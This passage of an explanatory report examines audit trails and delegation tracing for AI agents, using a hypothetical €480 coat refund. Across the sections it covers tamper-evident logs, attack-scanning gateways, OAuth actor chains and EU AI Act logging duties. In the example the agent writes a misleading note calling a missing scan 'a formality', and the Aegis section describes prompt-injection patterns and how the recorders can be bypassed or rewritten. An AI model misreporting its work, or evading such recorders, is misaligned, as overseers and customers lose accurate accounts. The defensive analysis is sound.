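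A transparency log is meant to prevent that. It is an append-only list, open to inspection, whose operator issues a receipt for each signed statement it accepts. Kuehlewind and Birkholz write that, after the receipt, nobody can deny that the record existed with that content, and no auditor with read access can be shown a different history. If the vendor registered two versions, both would be visible. But the retailer and the vendor have to agree on a log, and on a rule that unregistered records don't count.

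None of these methods shows that the recording software worked properly. Remote attestation addresses this by having the computer's hardware measure the running program and sign the result. The retailer can compare this measurement with that of the recorder's published version to check whether the vendor has modified it. *Right to History* (2026) describes a recorder for personal agents that protects its log against an untrusted agent. Running the recorder inside a hardware enclave, a protected area of the processor, would also protect the log against attackers with privileged control of the machine. But attestation doesn't show whether the vendor gave the agent another route to the refund system that bypasses the recorder.

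### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues include evidence integrity among their five dimensions of auditability, and they rank a log's protection on a four-level scale. The last column applies the scale to the coat refund.

| Level | Protection | Who could still alter the denial unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | Nothing reveals a change | Anyone who can write to the log |
| 1. Append-only | The store refuses to delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them | Whoever administers the store |
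| 2. Hash-chained | Each entry contains the digest of the one before | Anyone who can rewrite the rest of the log |
| 3. Signed | A third party can verify signatures on entries or batches | Whoever holds the signing key and can rewrite the log |

The scale ranks techniques regardless of who controls them. A log that the vendor signs with its own key reaches the top level. An append-only store run by the retailer's compliance team gets only level 1, though it would protect the retailer better against the vendor. Outside timestamps, transparency logs and attestation don't have levels of their own.

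Sharif recommends a similar arrangement, in which the agent's operator keeps a searchable copy of the log for daily use and a different party keeps an append-only copy. They compare the copies every hour or every day and treat any difference as a serious incident. For a retailer with a few hundred refunds a day, this is simpler than most of the cryptography and possibly more effective.

### Aegis, a gateway that blocks and records

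Aegis combines an independent recorder with checks before each action. A small piece of software inside the agent's program intercepts every tool call, pauses the agent and sends the call to a gateway. The gateway extracts all text from the arguments, including text hidden up to 32 layers deep, and scans it for 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as commands that would alter a database or messages that tell the model to ignore its instructions. It also checks the call against the organisation's policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. The audit layer signs each record with a key specific to the agent and adds it to a hash chain.

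Yuan and colleagues tested the gateway on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them before execution. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless tool calls (1.2%), all database queries containing the word "OR", which also appears in a common attack. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, which users would not notice because a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

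The tests were small, and the researchers drew the 48 attacks from documented techniques, which the patterns also target. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, blocking all 48 would be compatible with a miss rate of about 6%. The researchers measured the delay on a local installation, whereas a retailer's gateway might be in another data centre. They acknowledge that new kinds of attack may get through. The results support the claim that such a gateway is fast and blocks familiar attacks. However, the researchers did not report any attempt to tamper with the audit trail, so the results provide little evidence of how reliable the log would be in a dispute.

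Aegis would probably not have prevented the coat refund. The request for €480 contains no suspicious text. A policy could limit the amount, but it couldn't check the scan status, because policies examine the call's arguments and the status is in the warehouse's software. The retailer would have to make the scan status a required argument and check that the agent filled it in correctly. A held call also expires after five minutes, and the staff member in the example took 40. But the reviewer's screen shows the tool's full arguments and the warnings from the scan, so she would have had more information than the agent's note.

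The design assumes that the intercepting software and the gateway are trustworthy, and it does not cover calls that bypass them. If the vendor operates both, the retailer still has to trust the vendor.

### Agent Flight Recorder and public anchoring

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) addresses the case where two companies disagree and neither accepts the other's log. Its recorder writes each action as a structured event with eight parts: the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the information the agent used, the software versions, and who delegated the task. The approval part includes the prompt the approver saw, which the retailer lacks. The recorder omits the model's reasoning, partly because providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

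A hash chain links the events, and the recorder then groups them into batches of, say, 100. It hashes the digests in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one digest remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last digest is its root. To prove that the coat's denial belongs to a batch, the retailer needs only the event record and seven other digests, because seven rounds of pairing are enough for 100 events. It doesn't have to reveal any other shopper's case. The recorder combines each batch's root *M* with the result for the previous batch:

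`R(t) = H(M(t) || R(t-1))`

Here `H` is the hash function and `||` joins two values. The recorder publishes only `R(t)` and a pointer to the previous value. Both go on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain and no single company can rewrite.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions and ran their verifier after each change. In a fork, someone keeps two different continuations of the same log and shows each to a different auditor.

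| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle batches | With public anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed edits and deletions only at the last event. The 90% therefore reflects the choice of ten test positions, and a random edit would go undetected much less often. The bottom row is more important because both branches of a fork are valid chains, so an auditor can detect the fork only by comparing them with something published earlier. The results in the Merkle column also depend on the attacker not changing the batch's stored digests. Someone who controls the machine could rebuild an entire batch before it is published.

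The overhead is low. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Publishing the results for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated these dollar amounts from 100 test transactions, using assumed prices. Most of the timing data come from synthetic workloads, with five short runs of a real coding agent (38 events) as a check.

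The retailer may not need a blockchain. The researchers say that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that have agreed on an auditor, which a vendor and its client can do in their contract. They did not test their system against those alternatives. Anchoring also still requires some agreement, because an outsider must know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. Somebody must also keep the readable records, because if they are lost, the published digest proves only that a log existed.

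The recorder also can't protect events it has not yet published. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, someone who takes over the machine has up to 100 seconds to rewrite recent events. A company could also delay publication on purpose, and only an outside observer would notice.

### When a faithful record is false or incomplete

The misleading sentence in which the agent called the scan a formality would pass every check described so far. A valid signature and timestamp would prove only that the agent wrote it at 14:04. If the warehouse's software had wrongly reported a scan, the chain would preserve that error too. An attacker who has taken over the recorder can also sign false new entries, although older published ones remain protected.

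Records can also be missing from the start. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system does not aim for completeness, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace. The approval in the retailer's ticketing system could go missing this way. Nian and colleagues add that an investigator cannot strengthen a log's integrity after the fact.

A retailer can find some of the gaps in its audit trail by comparing it with logs that other companies keep for their own purposes. Every refund on the payment company's statement should match an approval and a payment record in the retailer's trail. A refund without a matching approval would show that a record is missing or that nobody approved the refund. This check works well for money but less well for changes that no other company records.

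The links between records can be missing too. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) compares ordinary logs from multi-agent systems with a fuller view that preserves the links between events. Investigators could better identify the agent behind a problem when the records connected who had permission for the task, who actually received the work, when the recipient first used its authority to act on it, and what verified consequence followed. For the coat, the records would link the note to the staff member who opened it, her approval, and the payment.

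### Recovering authorship when logs are missing

Sometimes only the text survives, for instance because someone pasted an agent's report into an email and the original log is gone. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing for texts written by several agents. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its model's word probabilities. Readers don't notice the shift, but an auditor who holds all the keys can move a window along the text, calculate which key fits best, and mark where one agent's writing ends and another's begins.

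In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8–86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. Two older watermarking schemes, which the researchers adapted to the task, reached 74–84%, so the improvement is moderate. Answer quality did not drop significantly in tests on arithmetic and school mathematics.

Finding the agent responsible for a failure is much harder than finding who wrote a passage. The researchers took failed multi-agent conversations in which annotators had marked the agent at fault, and removed all the agents' names. With the hidden signal, the system named the right agent in 21.5–24.5% of cases, depending on the procedure. Without it, the system did so in at most 4.2%. Even with the names intact, the instrumented system was right in only 33–54% of cases, so much of the difficulty is in judging fault.

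The method also requires every agent to cooperate in advance, and heavy rewriting of the text weakens the signal. The researchers did not test whether someone could forge another agent's signal. A vendor that rents its model may be unable to use the method, because the developer usually controls how the model chooses words. If the retailer had several agents and lost its logs, the method might show which of them wrote the note about the coat, provided the note was long enough, but it could not recover the missing scan, the approval or the payment.

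## How is an action traced across companies and agents?

Suppose that after the staff member approves the coat refund, the agent repeats its request, and the retailer's order system instructs the payment company to return the €480. The payment company logs the amount, the time and the service account that sent the instruction. Several of the retailer's programs share that account, so the log doesn't show that an AI agent, a vendor or a staff member was involved. The vendor's log ends with the agent's request, and the ticketing system records the approval but not the payment. An investigator can match the three logs by amount and time, but if the retailer refunded two €480 coats that afternoon, she has to guess which entries belong together.

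Kuehlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, describes this as a general gap. System logs, tracing tools and authorisation systems each capture one aspect of an action, but companies have no common way to connect what the user wanted, who passed authority to whom, which permissions applied and what the software did. In an example from the latest version of Kuehlewind and Birkholz's auditing draft, a consumer asks her agent for a cheap flight, the agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and that agent contacts an airline's agent. She ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel, and she can't tell which of the three agents was at fault.

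### What has to travel with the request

The payment company could log more if the request specified which agent is acting, which person or organisation the agent represents, and the limits of its authority.

A simple access key does none of this. In *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out that such a key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Current practice seems to be well behind. API Evangelist, a site that rates companies' programming interfaces, writes that almost every provider it has scored still authenticates agents with a long-lived key. This is one site's catalogue, not a survey, but it fits with Baron's finding that many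 organisations run agents under shared accounts.

Researchers proposed remedies before the standards bodies took up the matter. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends existing login standards with a token that describes the agent and a delegation token that links it to the user and limits what it may do. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of a system, such as one chat session, with information attached for anyone who deals with that instance. An investigator could use the identifier to find out whom to contact after an incident. The retailer's support agent may be holding hundreds of conversations at once, so the retailer would need an instance identifier, in addition to the delegation token showing that it authorised the agent, to trace the coat refund to a particular conversation.

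### Token exchange and the actor claim

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service. An authorisation server issues an access token, and the program presents it with each request. The token is often a signed JSON object whose fields are called claims. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020; IETF standard RFC 8693) defines how a program can trade a token it has received for a new one that works at the next service.

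The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. A program that impersonates someone has that person's rights, and the next service cannot tell the two apart. An agent that uses a team leader's login is in effect impersonating her. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the program and the person it acts for.

For the coat, the retailer's authorisation server first gives the agent a token that represents the customer service department, with the agent as the actor. The agent presents this token to the order system. The order system sends it back to the server as the "subject token", adds an "actor token" that identifies itself, and states which service it wants to call and with what rights. If the server agrees, it returns something like this:

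```
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "sub": "retailer-customer-service",
  "scope": "refund.create",
  "exp": 1791384360,
  "act": {
    "sub": "retailer-order-system",
    "act": { "sub": "vendor-support-agent" }
  },
  "audit": {
    "trace_id": "case-7f31",
    "parent_id": "approval-0092"
  }
}
```

`iss` is the issuer, `aud` the service that should accept the token, `sub` the party represented, and `exp` the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, the order system. The support agent acted earlier, so it is nested inside that claim. Each further exchange adds an outer layer, so the oldest actor is the most deeply nested. The `audit` claim comes from Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft, not from RFC 8693.

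The payment company can now log that a support agent took part, but it may not use that fact to decide whether to allow the refund. Under the standard, a service that applies access rules must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". If the retailer wants to stop agents from starting refunds above €200 without approval, its own systems have to enforce that rule before the token goes out.

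Three things can still go wrong. The actor token is optional, and a request without one can produce only an impersonation token. If a developer omits it, the refund still works but the log doesn't show the agent. The scope `refund.create` doesn't specify the €480 amount or the order number. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, a newer addition to OAuth, for permissions that detailed. Finally, an exchange doesn't firmly link the old token to the new one. If the retailer revokes the agent's token at 14:50, a token that the order system has already obtained may remain valid until it expires. A lifetime of one minute, as in the standard's example, keeps this risk small.

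The staff member is missing from the chain of actors too. She changed what the agent was allowed to do, but she didn't call any service. The token refers to her only through the number of an approval record, so someone has to keep that record and be able to find it.

### Proposals to close the gaps in the chain

RFC 8693 allows nested actors but doesn't specify how to preserve and check the whole chain across several token exchanges. A server could drop the support agent from the chain at the second exchange and still comply with the standard. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six profiles to fix this. They differ in whether they disclose the full chain, a subset of it or only the current actor.

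*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic problem, which is that different types of token have no consistent way to represent an actor or classify what kind of entity it is. In the example above, the payment company can't tell from the name `vendor-support-agent` whether the actor is an AI system or a human employee of the vendor. Both proposals are Internet-Drafts and may change.

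Transaction tokens can help trace an action within a single company. The IETF's *Transaction Tokens* (2026), a draft that was at version 11 in July, defines tokens that carry the user's identity, the program's identity and the authorisation context through a series of internal calls. The retailer could use them between its order system, ticketing software and accounts. But the draft limits them to a "trusted domain", and the coat refund passes from the vendor to the retailer and then to the payment company.

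*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), a separate draft, adds an `actor` field for the agent and a `principal` field for the person or system that set it to work. The principal is optional for autonomous agents, which seems a mistake if the tokens are meant to support accountability. Nobody is watching an agent that runs overnight by itself, so investigators have an even greater need for the name of the responsible organisation. The retailer could always enter its own name.

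### A shared trace identifier

The `trace_id` is the simplest field in the sample token and perhaps the most useful. The vendor, the retailer and the payment company each store it with their own records, so an investigator can search all three logs for `case-7f31` instead of comparing amounts and times. Software engineers already pass such identifiers between programs to find slow or faulty components. W3C, the web standards body, has a standard for this, Trace Context, but Kuehlewind and Birkholz note that it would need additions for identity, delegation and authorisation.

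A trace identifier doesn't grant any rights, and by itself it proves little, because a program can copy one from an unrelated case. If the identifier is inside a signed token, the signature at least shows that the issuer included it. The identifier also has to stay with the case through its 40-minute wait for a person. If the vendor's software opens a ticket without it, the trail ends at the handoff and the approval starts a new trail. A handoff token could carry both the identifier and the state of the task, though the token wouldn't by itself authorize the recipient to do anything.

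### Four kinds of record from separate parties

The May 2026 draft by Kuehlewind and Birkholz combines these pieces in one architecture. Each party keeps its own records, and a shared audit context connects them. This context contains the trace identifier, a reference to the preceding event and the identities involved. The draft proposes four types of record.

| Record type | What it captures | In the coat case | Who could write it |
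|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | The shopper's message, the agent's note, the staff member's approval | The vendor's chat software, the retailer's ticketing system |
| Action | An event in a system, at the point where it took effect | The denied request, the €480 payment | The order system, the payment company |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The retailer allows the agent to refund up to €200 | The retailer's authorisation server |
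| Authorisation transition | A change in what someone may do | The limit for this order rises from €200 to €480 | The retailer's authorisation server |

The authorisation-transition record is the most original of the four. In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample, it contains the previous permissions, the new ones, the event that triggered the change and the person responsible. By replaying these records in order, an auditor can determine what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. For example, the agent could refund €200 at 14:03, and at 14:45 it could refund €480 on this one order because a named staff member had approved it.

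Such a record would also make the error in the coat case easier to see, because it would show that the approval changed the amount but have no entry for the missing scan. This works only if the retailer treats the scan as a condition of the agent's permission. If the scan check is only a rule inside the order system, no permission changed, so the record would not show the error.

The `parent_id` field in the sample records can also hold only one preceding event, but the payment depended on both the approval and the state of the return. A retailer that adopted the format would want the field to hold a list. The draft is also slightly inconsistent about the payment company. In its overview, outside services produce "service records", which are not among the four types. For the payment company, this seems to mean an action record.

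When authority passes between companies, the delegation record must also make sense to an auditor at either company who has no access to the other's systems. If the vendor's log describes the agent's permission with an internal code such as `tier-2`, the retailer can't tell what the agent was allowed to do.

### The status of the draft

Kuehlewind and Birkholz published a second version, which expires on 11 March 2027, on 7 September 2026 under a shorter title, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. It presents the architecture as useful for complex automated workflows in general, with AI agents as the main case. It also adds an option for each agent to keep its own record store and send copies to the other agent's store over their existing connection. The four record types are unchanged.

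It remains an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and its field names are placeholders. In May, Kuehlewind asked the IETF for a meeting to form a working group on the subject and proposed a chair. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. The public entry gives no reason, so the decision does not show what the IETF thinks of the design. Still, a vendor and a retailer that want a common audit context in 2026 will have to agree on one themselves.

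### NIST's work and the agent protocols

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper for a possible project to demonstrate how companies can apply identity standards to agents. NIST released it on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. It is mostly questions, some of them very basic. NIST asks what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. It also asks about auditing and non-repudiation.

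The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's announcement of a conference session. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". NIST is still collecting comments there to settle the project's scope and has not yet drafted the project description. NIST currently has no agent identity standard that a retailer could require its vendor to meet.

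The work is also about agents inside organisations, which is the easier part of the problem. NIST acknowledges in its post that companies have little or no control over the identity of agents that consumers bring. If the shopper's own agent had used her password to ask for the refund, the retailer might not have been able to tell it from her.

Adoption is equally early in the protocols that connect agents. Prasad and colleagues' earlier draft, from April 2026, says that programs using the Model Context Protocol or Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, may receive a token and exchange it to call another program. It finds no standard way to preserve the delegation chain in these exchanges. Vouched, an identity company, has proposed an additional layer called MCPI with agent identities, delegation credentials and audit trails. W3C's *CCG Atlantic* minutes (2026) record a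 live demonstration of MCPI in April and a plan to develop it into a standard. The IETF also held a meeting on agent communication protocols on 23 July to discuss forming a working group. These developments show interest, but they don't show that companies have begun to exchange delegation chains in ordinary business.

### Why permission does not establish cause

If everyone had adopted all of this, an investigator could find a complete chain for the coat, showing that the retailer authorised the agent, the staff member raised the limit, the order system obtained a valid token, and the payment company checked it and paid. She would know that each party had permission for its step, but not why the retailer paid for a coat it never received.

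At least three explanations fit the same chain. The word "formality" may have misled the staff member. Her screen may have hidden the scan status. Or the order system, which had denied the first request, may have treated her approval as clearing both blockers, when it should have refused again because there was still no scan. In that case, it would have paid even if the note had been accurate. Finding out requires a test, such as repeating the request in a copy of the system with an approval but no scan.

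Kuehlewind and Birkholz write that the shared context lets an auditor reconstruct a "causal chain". The references link the payment to the approval and the approval to the note, but Ojewale and colleagues' caution that audit trails don't prove causes also applies to these references.

A delegation chain also leaves out people who influenced the result without passing on any authority, such as those who wrote the agent's instructions and designed the ticketing screen. Conversely, the retailer's authorisation server appears in every token but may have had nothing to do with what went wrong. Companies that look only at the chain to decide who was at fault will blame whoever signed something, even if someone outside it caused the problem.

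### Privacy, secrecy and the lack of a reason to share

The information investigators use to trace an action can also be used to track customers. If one identifier accompanies a customer's request through several companies, they can combine what each knows about her. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that the context can reveal who took part earlier, roughly how large the workflow is and how it is structured, and that companies already use similar tracing data to profile accounts. Publishing only a digest of a record still reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

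Their warning also applies to commercial secrets. A vendor may not want its clients to know that it passes difficult cases to another firm's agent, or how many steps its product needs. The profiles that disclose only part of the chain would protect the vendor, but the error might have happened in the hidden part.

The best compromise in the draft is probably to replace the chain with a meaningless code at the company boundary, and to keep the record of what the code stands for at the company where the request came from. The payment company would store `9c2e`, and only the retailer could look up that it stands for the support agent, the order system and approval 0092. The payment company doesn't need those details to make a refund. An auditor then depends on the retailer to keep that record and hand it over, which is a weakness if the retailer is under suspicion.

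Parties that have no reason to take part are harder to deal with. Kuehlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. Refusal may be less common than indifference. The payment company loses nothing when a coat goes missing, but it would have to pay for software changes that help a retailer settle an argument with a vendor.

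As the vendor's client, the retailer can contractually require it to use the retailer's trace identifier and send a copy of each record while the case is still open, much like the option in the September draft. Then the retailer doesn't have to ask for the log after a dispute has begun, when the vendor has the most reason to delay. The retailer probably can't dictate anything to a large payment company, but it may not have to. Many payment services already let a merchant attach its own reference to a transaction, and they show that reference on the statement. A retailer that uses the trace identifier as the reference can tell the two €480 coats apart without waiting for a new standard.

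## Which records do laws and standards require?

The retailer can get copies of the vendor's records and a shared case number by contract, but a statute may require some records whatever the two companies agree. A statute binds every company within its scope. A technical standard is voluntary unless a statute, or a contract the company has signed, refers to it. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on logging, but they probably don't apply to the coat refund. Older rules on accounting, card payments and personal data apply at least in part.

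### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires logs only from systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, here the vendor, and the deployer is again the retailer.

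Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system consulted, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out which events are relevant. The article doesn't require a hash chain, a signature or a pre-execution record.

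artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires.

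The words "under its control" matter when two companies share a system. A vendor that hosts the agent controls the log of the agent's calls, while the retailer controls only what it stores. The staff member's approval is in the retailer's ticketing system, which arguably isn't part of the AI system and doesn't generate that system's logs. The six-month rule might therefore not cover the approval, even if the agent were high-risk.

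Having a retention policy is also not enough. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that most mid-sized companies have one but often cannot prove that it covers the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### The new dates

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing Articles 12, 19 or 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The main reasons given in the Omnibus are late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

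Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could sell a high-risk agent in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without ever meeting the logging rules. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the language model counts as a significant design change, which is likely to be an important question because few agents stay unchanged for long.

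### Why a support agent may fall outside the duties

A system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. A refund agent isn't a safety component, so only Annex III could apply. The annex lists uses in eight areas, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the list as exhaustive. Retail refunds aren't on it. The closest entries concern access to essential services, including eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The credit entry excludes systems used exclusively for customer service, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary.

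Under the draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not on the amount of money involved. Having a human reviewer doesn't change that purpose. An agent that helps a clerk assess a €200 loan could therefore fall under the high-risk rules, while one that refunds €48,000 without human approval could be exempt from them.

The retailer's agent could still become high-risk by accident. If the retailer lets shoppers pay for coats in instalments and asks the vendor to have the agent judge who can afford them, the agent is assessing creditworthiness. Splitting the work between two agents would not help, because under the draft guidelines linked agents count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A disclaimer may not help either. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, writes that providers who market general-purpose AI for areas such as recruitment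 may not avoid the high-risk class by excluding such uses in their terms of service.

The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* reports that the Commission plans separate guidance on the duties themselves. That guidance could clarify which events are "relevant" for Article 12.

An AI support agent outside the high-risk class still has to meet transparency duties. According to the commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, these duties cover systems that interact with people, such as chatbots. A shopper should know that she is dealing with AI, but the transparency duties don't require anyone to log her refund.

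### Errors in the Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif presents the Agent Audit Trail format as a way to comply with the AI Act, but the draft describes the Act incorrectly in several places.

| Subject | The draft's account | The law in force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12(2) | Logging must conform to recognised standards or common specifications | Logging must cover events relevant to three purposes |
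| Application date | Full application on 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 for high-risk logging |
| Six-month minimum | In Article 12 | In Articles 19 and 26(6) |
| Period of use, database, matching input, verifier | Requirements for high-risk systems generally | Requirements for remote biometric identification only |

The phrase about recognised standards was in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, which may be where the error comes from. The draft's date was already outdated when Sharif published version 01 on 19 August 2026, because the Omnibus had entered into force on 27 July. Even before the Omnibus, some of the Act's rules were not due to apply until August 2027. The draft's compliance checklist also cites a nonexistent Article 12(4) on credit institutions.

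Because of these mistakes, a vendor cannot rely on the checklist to show legal compliance, and a retailer shouldn't accept the claim that the law already requires such a format. The mistakes don't make the format worse as a log. The draft's retention periods, 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others, are only recommendations.

### Two logging standards

Sharif maps the format to two further standards and misdescribes both. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging, but Sharif's draft calls it a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems, which is ISO/IEC 5338. ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, and companies are meant to use it with a risk management system. National standards bodies were asked to comment and vote on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 in 2025.

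prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, although the draft describes it as a general standard on transparency. It is the first part of a framework on trustworthy AI that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing to support the AI Act. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

The status of these documents matters because a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. A draft doesn't give this protection, nor does an international standard by itself. If a vendor advertises compliance with prEN 18229-1, the retailer should ask which version it means and whether the final text differs.

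The 2026 Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) includes logging advice for developers and deployers that came out of the May 2026 meeting in Singapore. It lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the main report, which gives the advice some weight, but following it is also voluntary unless a contract requires it.

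### Card payments and health records

PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, shows how a standard can become binding without a statute. Card companies and banks impose it by contract on merchants and other businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Version 4.0.1 requires logs of each user's access to card data, administrators' actions, failed logins and access to the logs themselves, among other events. Every entry must identify the user, the type of event, the time, the result, where the event originated and what it affected. Companies must keep this history for at least 12 months, with the most recent three months immediately available. (Sharif cites the retention rule as 10.7, its number in version 3. It is now 10.5.)

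If the payment company holds the card number and the retailer's agent works only with order numbers, most of this is the payment company's responsibility. But a shopper may type her card number and security code into the chat, and a vendor that logs full conversations would then be storing card data. PCI DSS prohibits merchants and their suppliers from keeping the security code after authorisation, even in encrypted form, so the vendor has to remove it before writing the log.

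The US rule for health care is less precise. Suppose a hospital uses a similar agent to refund overcharged patients, and the agent reads their treatment records. The HIPAA Security Rule requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information, and regular reviews of records such as audit logs, but it doesn't list the fields those records must contain. The hospital must keep the documentation the rule requires for six years after it was created or last in effect, whichever is later.

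It is less clear whether the six-year period covers every line of an access log. The period applies to policies and to required records of actions, activities and assessments, and the rule sets no separate period for raw logs. A hospital that keeps the relevant logs for six years follows the cautious reading. Its vendor would normally be a "business associate", so the hospital must have a contract with the vendor on protecting the data, and parts of HIPAA bind the vendor directly.

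### Full logs and data protection

When the support agent looks up the coat order, the retailer's system may return the shopper's name, address and phone number along with the price. All of this goes to the language model as text. If the vendor logs the full reply, it has a copy of the retailer's customer data, and the model developer may have another. Each copy is another place the data could leak from.

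The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, leaves the GDPR unaffected, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

The most useful evidence in the coat case contains little personal data, so the conflict is smaller than it first appears. An auditor needs the order number, amounts, times, scan status, note and approval, but not the shopper's address or remarks about the weather. The easiest fix is to limit the lookup tool to the price and scan status. The agent then never receives the address, and nobody has to delete it from three logs later.

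Some personal data will still get into the records through free text, such as the shopper's messages and the agent's note. Redaction software can mask names and card numbers before storage. If the vendor computes a digest of the text before redaction, anyone who still has a copy of the original can use the digest to confirm what was removed, but the digest is derived from the data the vendor wanted to remove. Computing the digest after redaction avoids this problem but leaves no evidence of what the masked parts contained.

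Access limits help protect the data that must remain. The retailer's support team may need the last few weeks of cases, while only an investigator needs old conversations in full. The system should also record who reads the log. The trail contains data about employees too, including how long the staff member took to approve the refund. If the retailer used this data in an AI system that rates its staff, that system could fall under Annex III, which covers the management of workers.

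### Why a digest may still be personal data

Sharif's draft replaces parameters and messages with digests and states that nobody can reverse a digest to recover the original. That is mathematically true, but someone could still guess the original and check whether its digest matches. Suppose the refund call contains an eight-digit order number and the amount, and someone knows that the amount was €480. At the draft's estimate of about 0.11 milliseconds to prepare and hash a record, one ordinary computer could try all 100 million possible order numbers in about three hours. It would find the matching number, which can be traced to the shopper.

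Mixing a secret key into the digest prevents anyone without the key from doing this. A retailer that has the key and its order records can still match the digest to the order. Under the GDPR, such data is pseudonymised, and it generally remains personal data for anyone who can link it back to a person.

For other recipients, whether a digest is personal data depends on whether they can realistically identify the person. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for every recipient. The operator of an outside transparency log, with no access to the retailer's keys or orders, might not be handling personal data, though the retailer would be. A company that publishes digests where nobody can erase them should therefore publish only a root that covers a large batch of records, as Agent Flight Recorder does, and never a digest of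 a single refund.

The draft describes its digests as privacy protection but later, inconsistently, tells companies to identify the records that contain personal data "even in hashed form", which is the safer advice.

### Erasure and tombstone records

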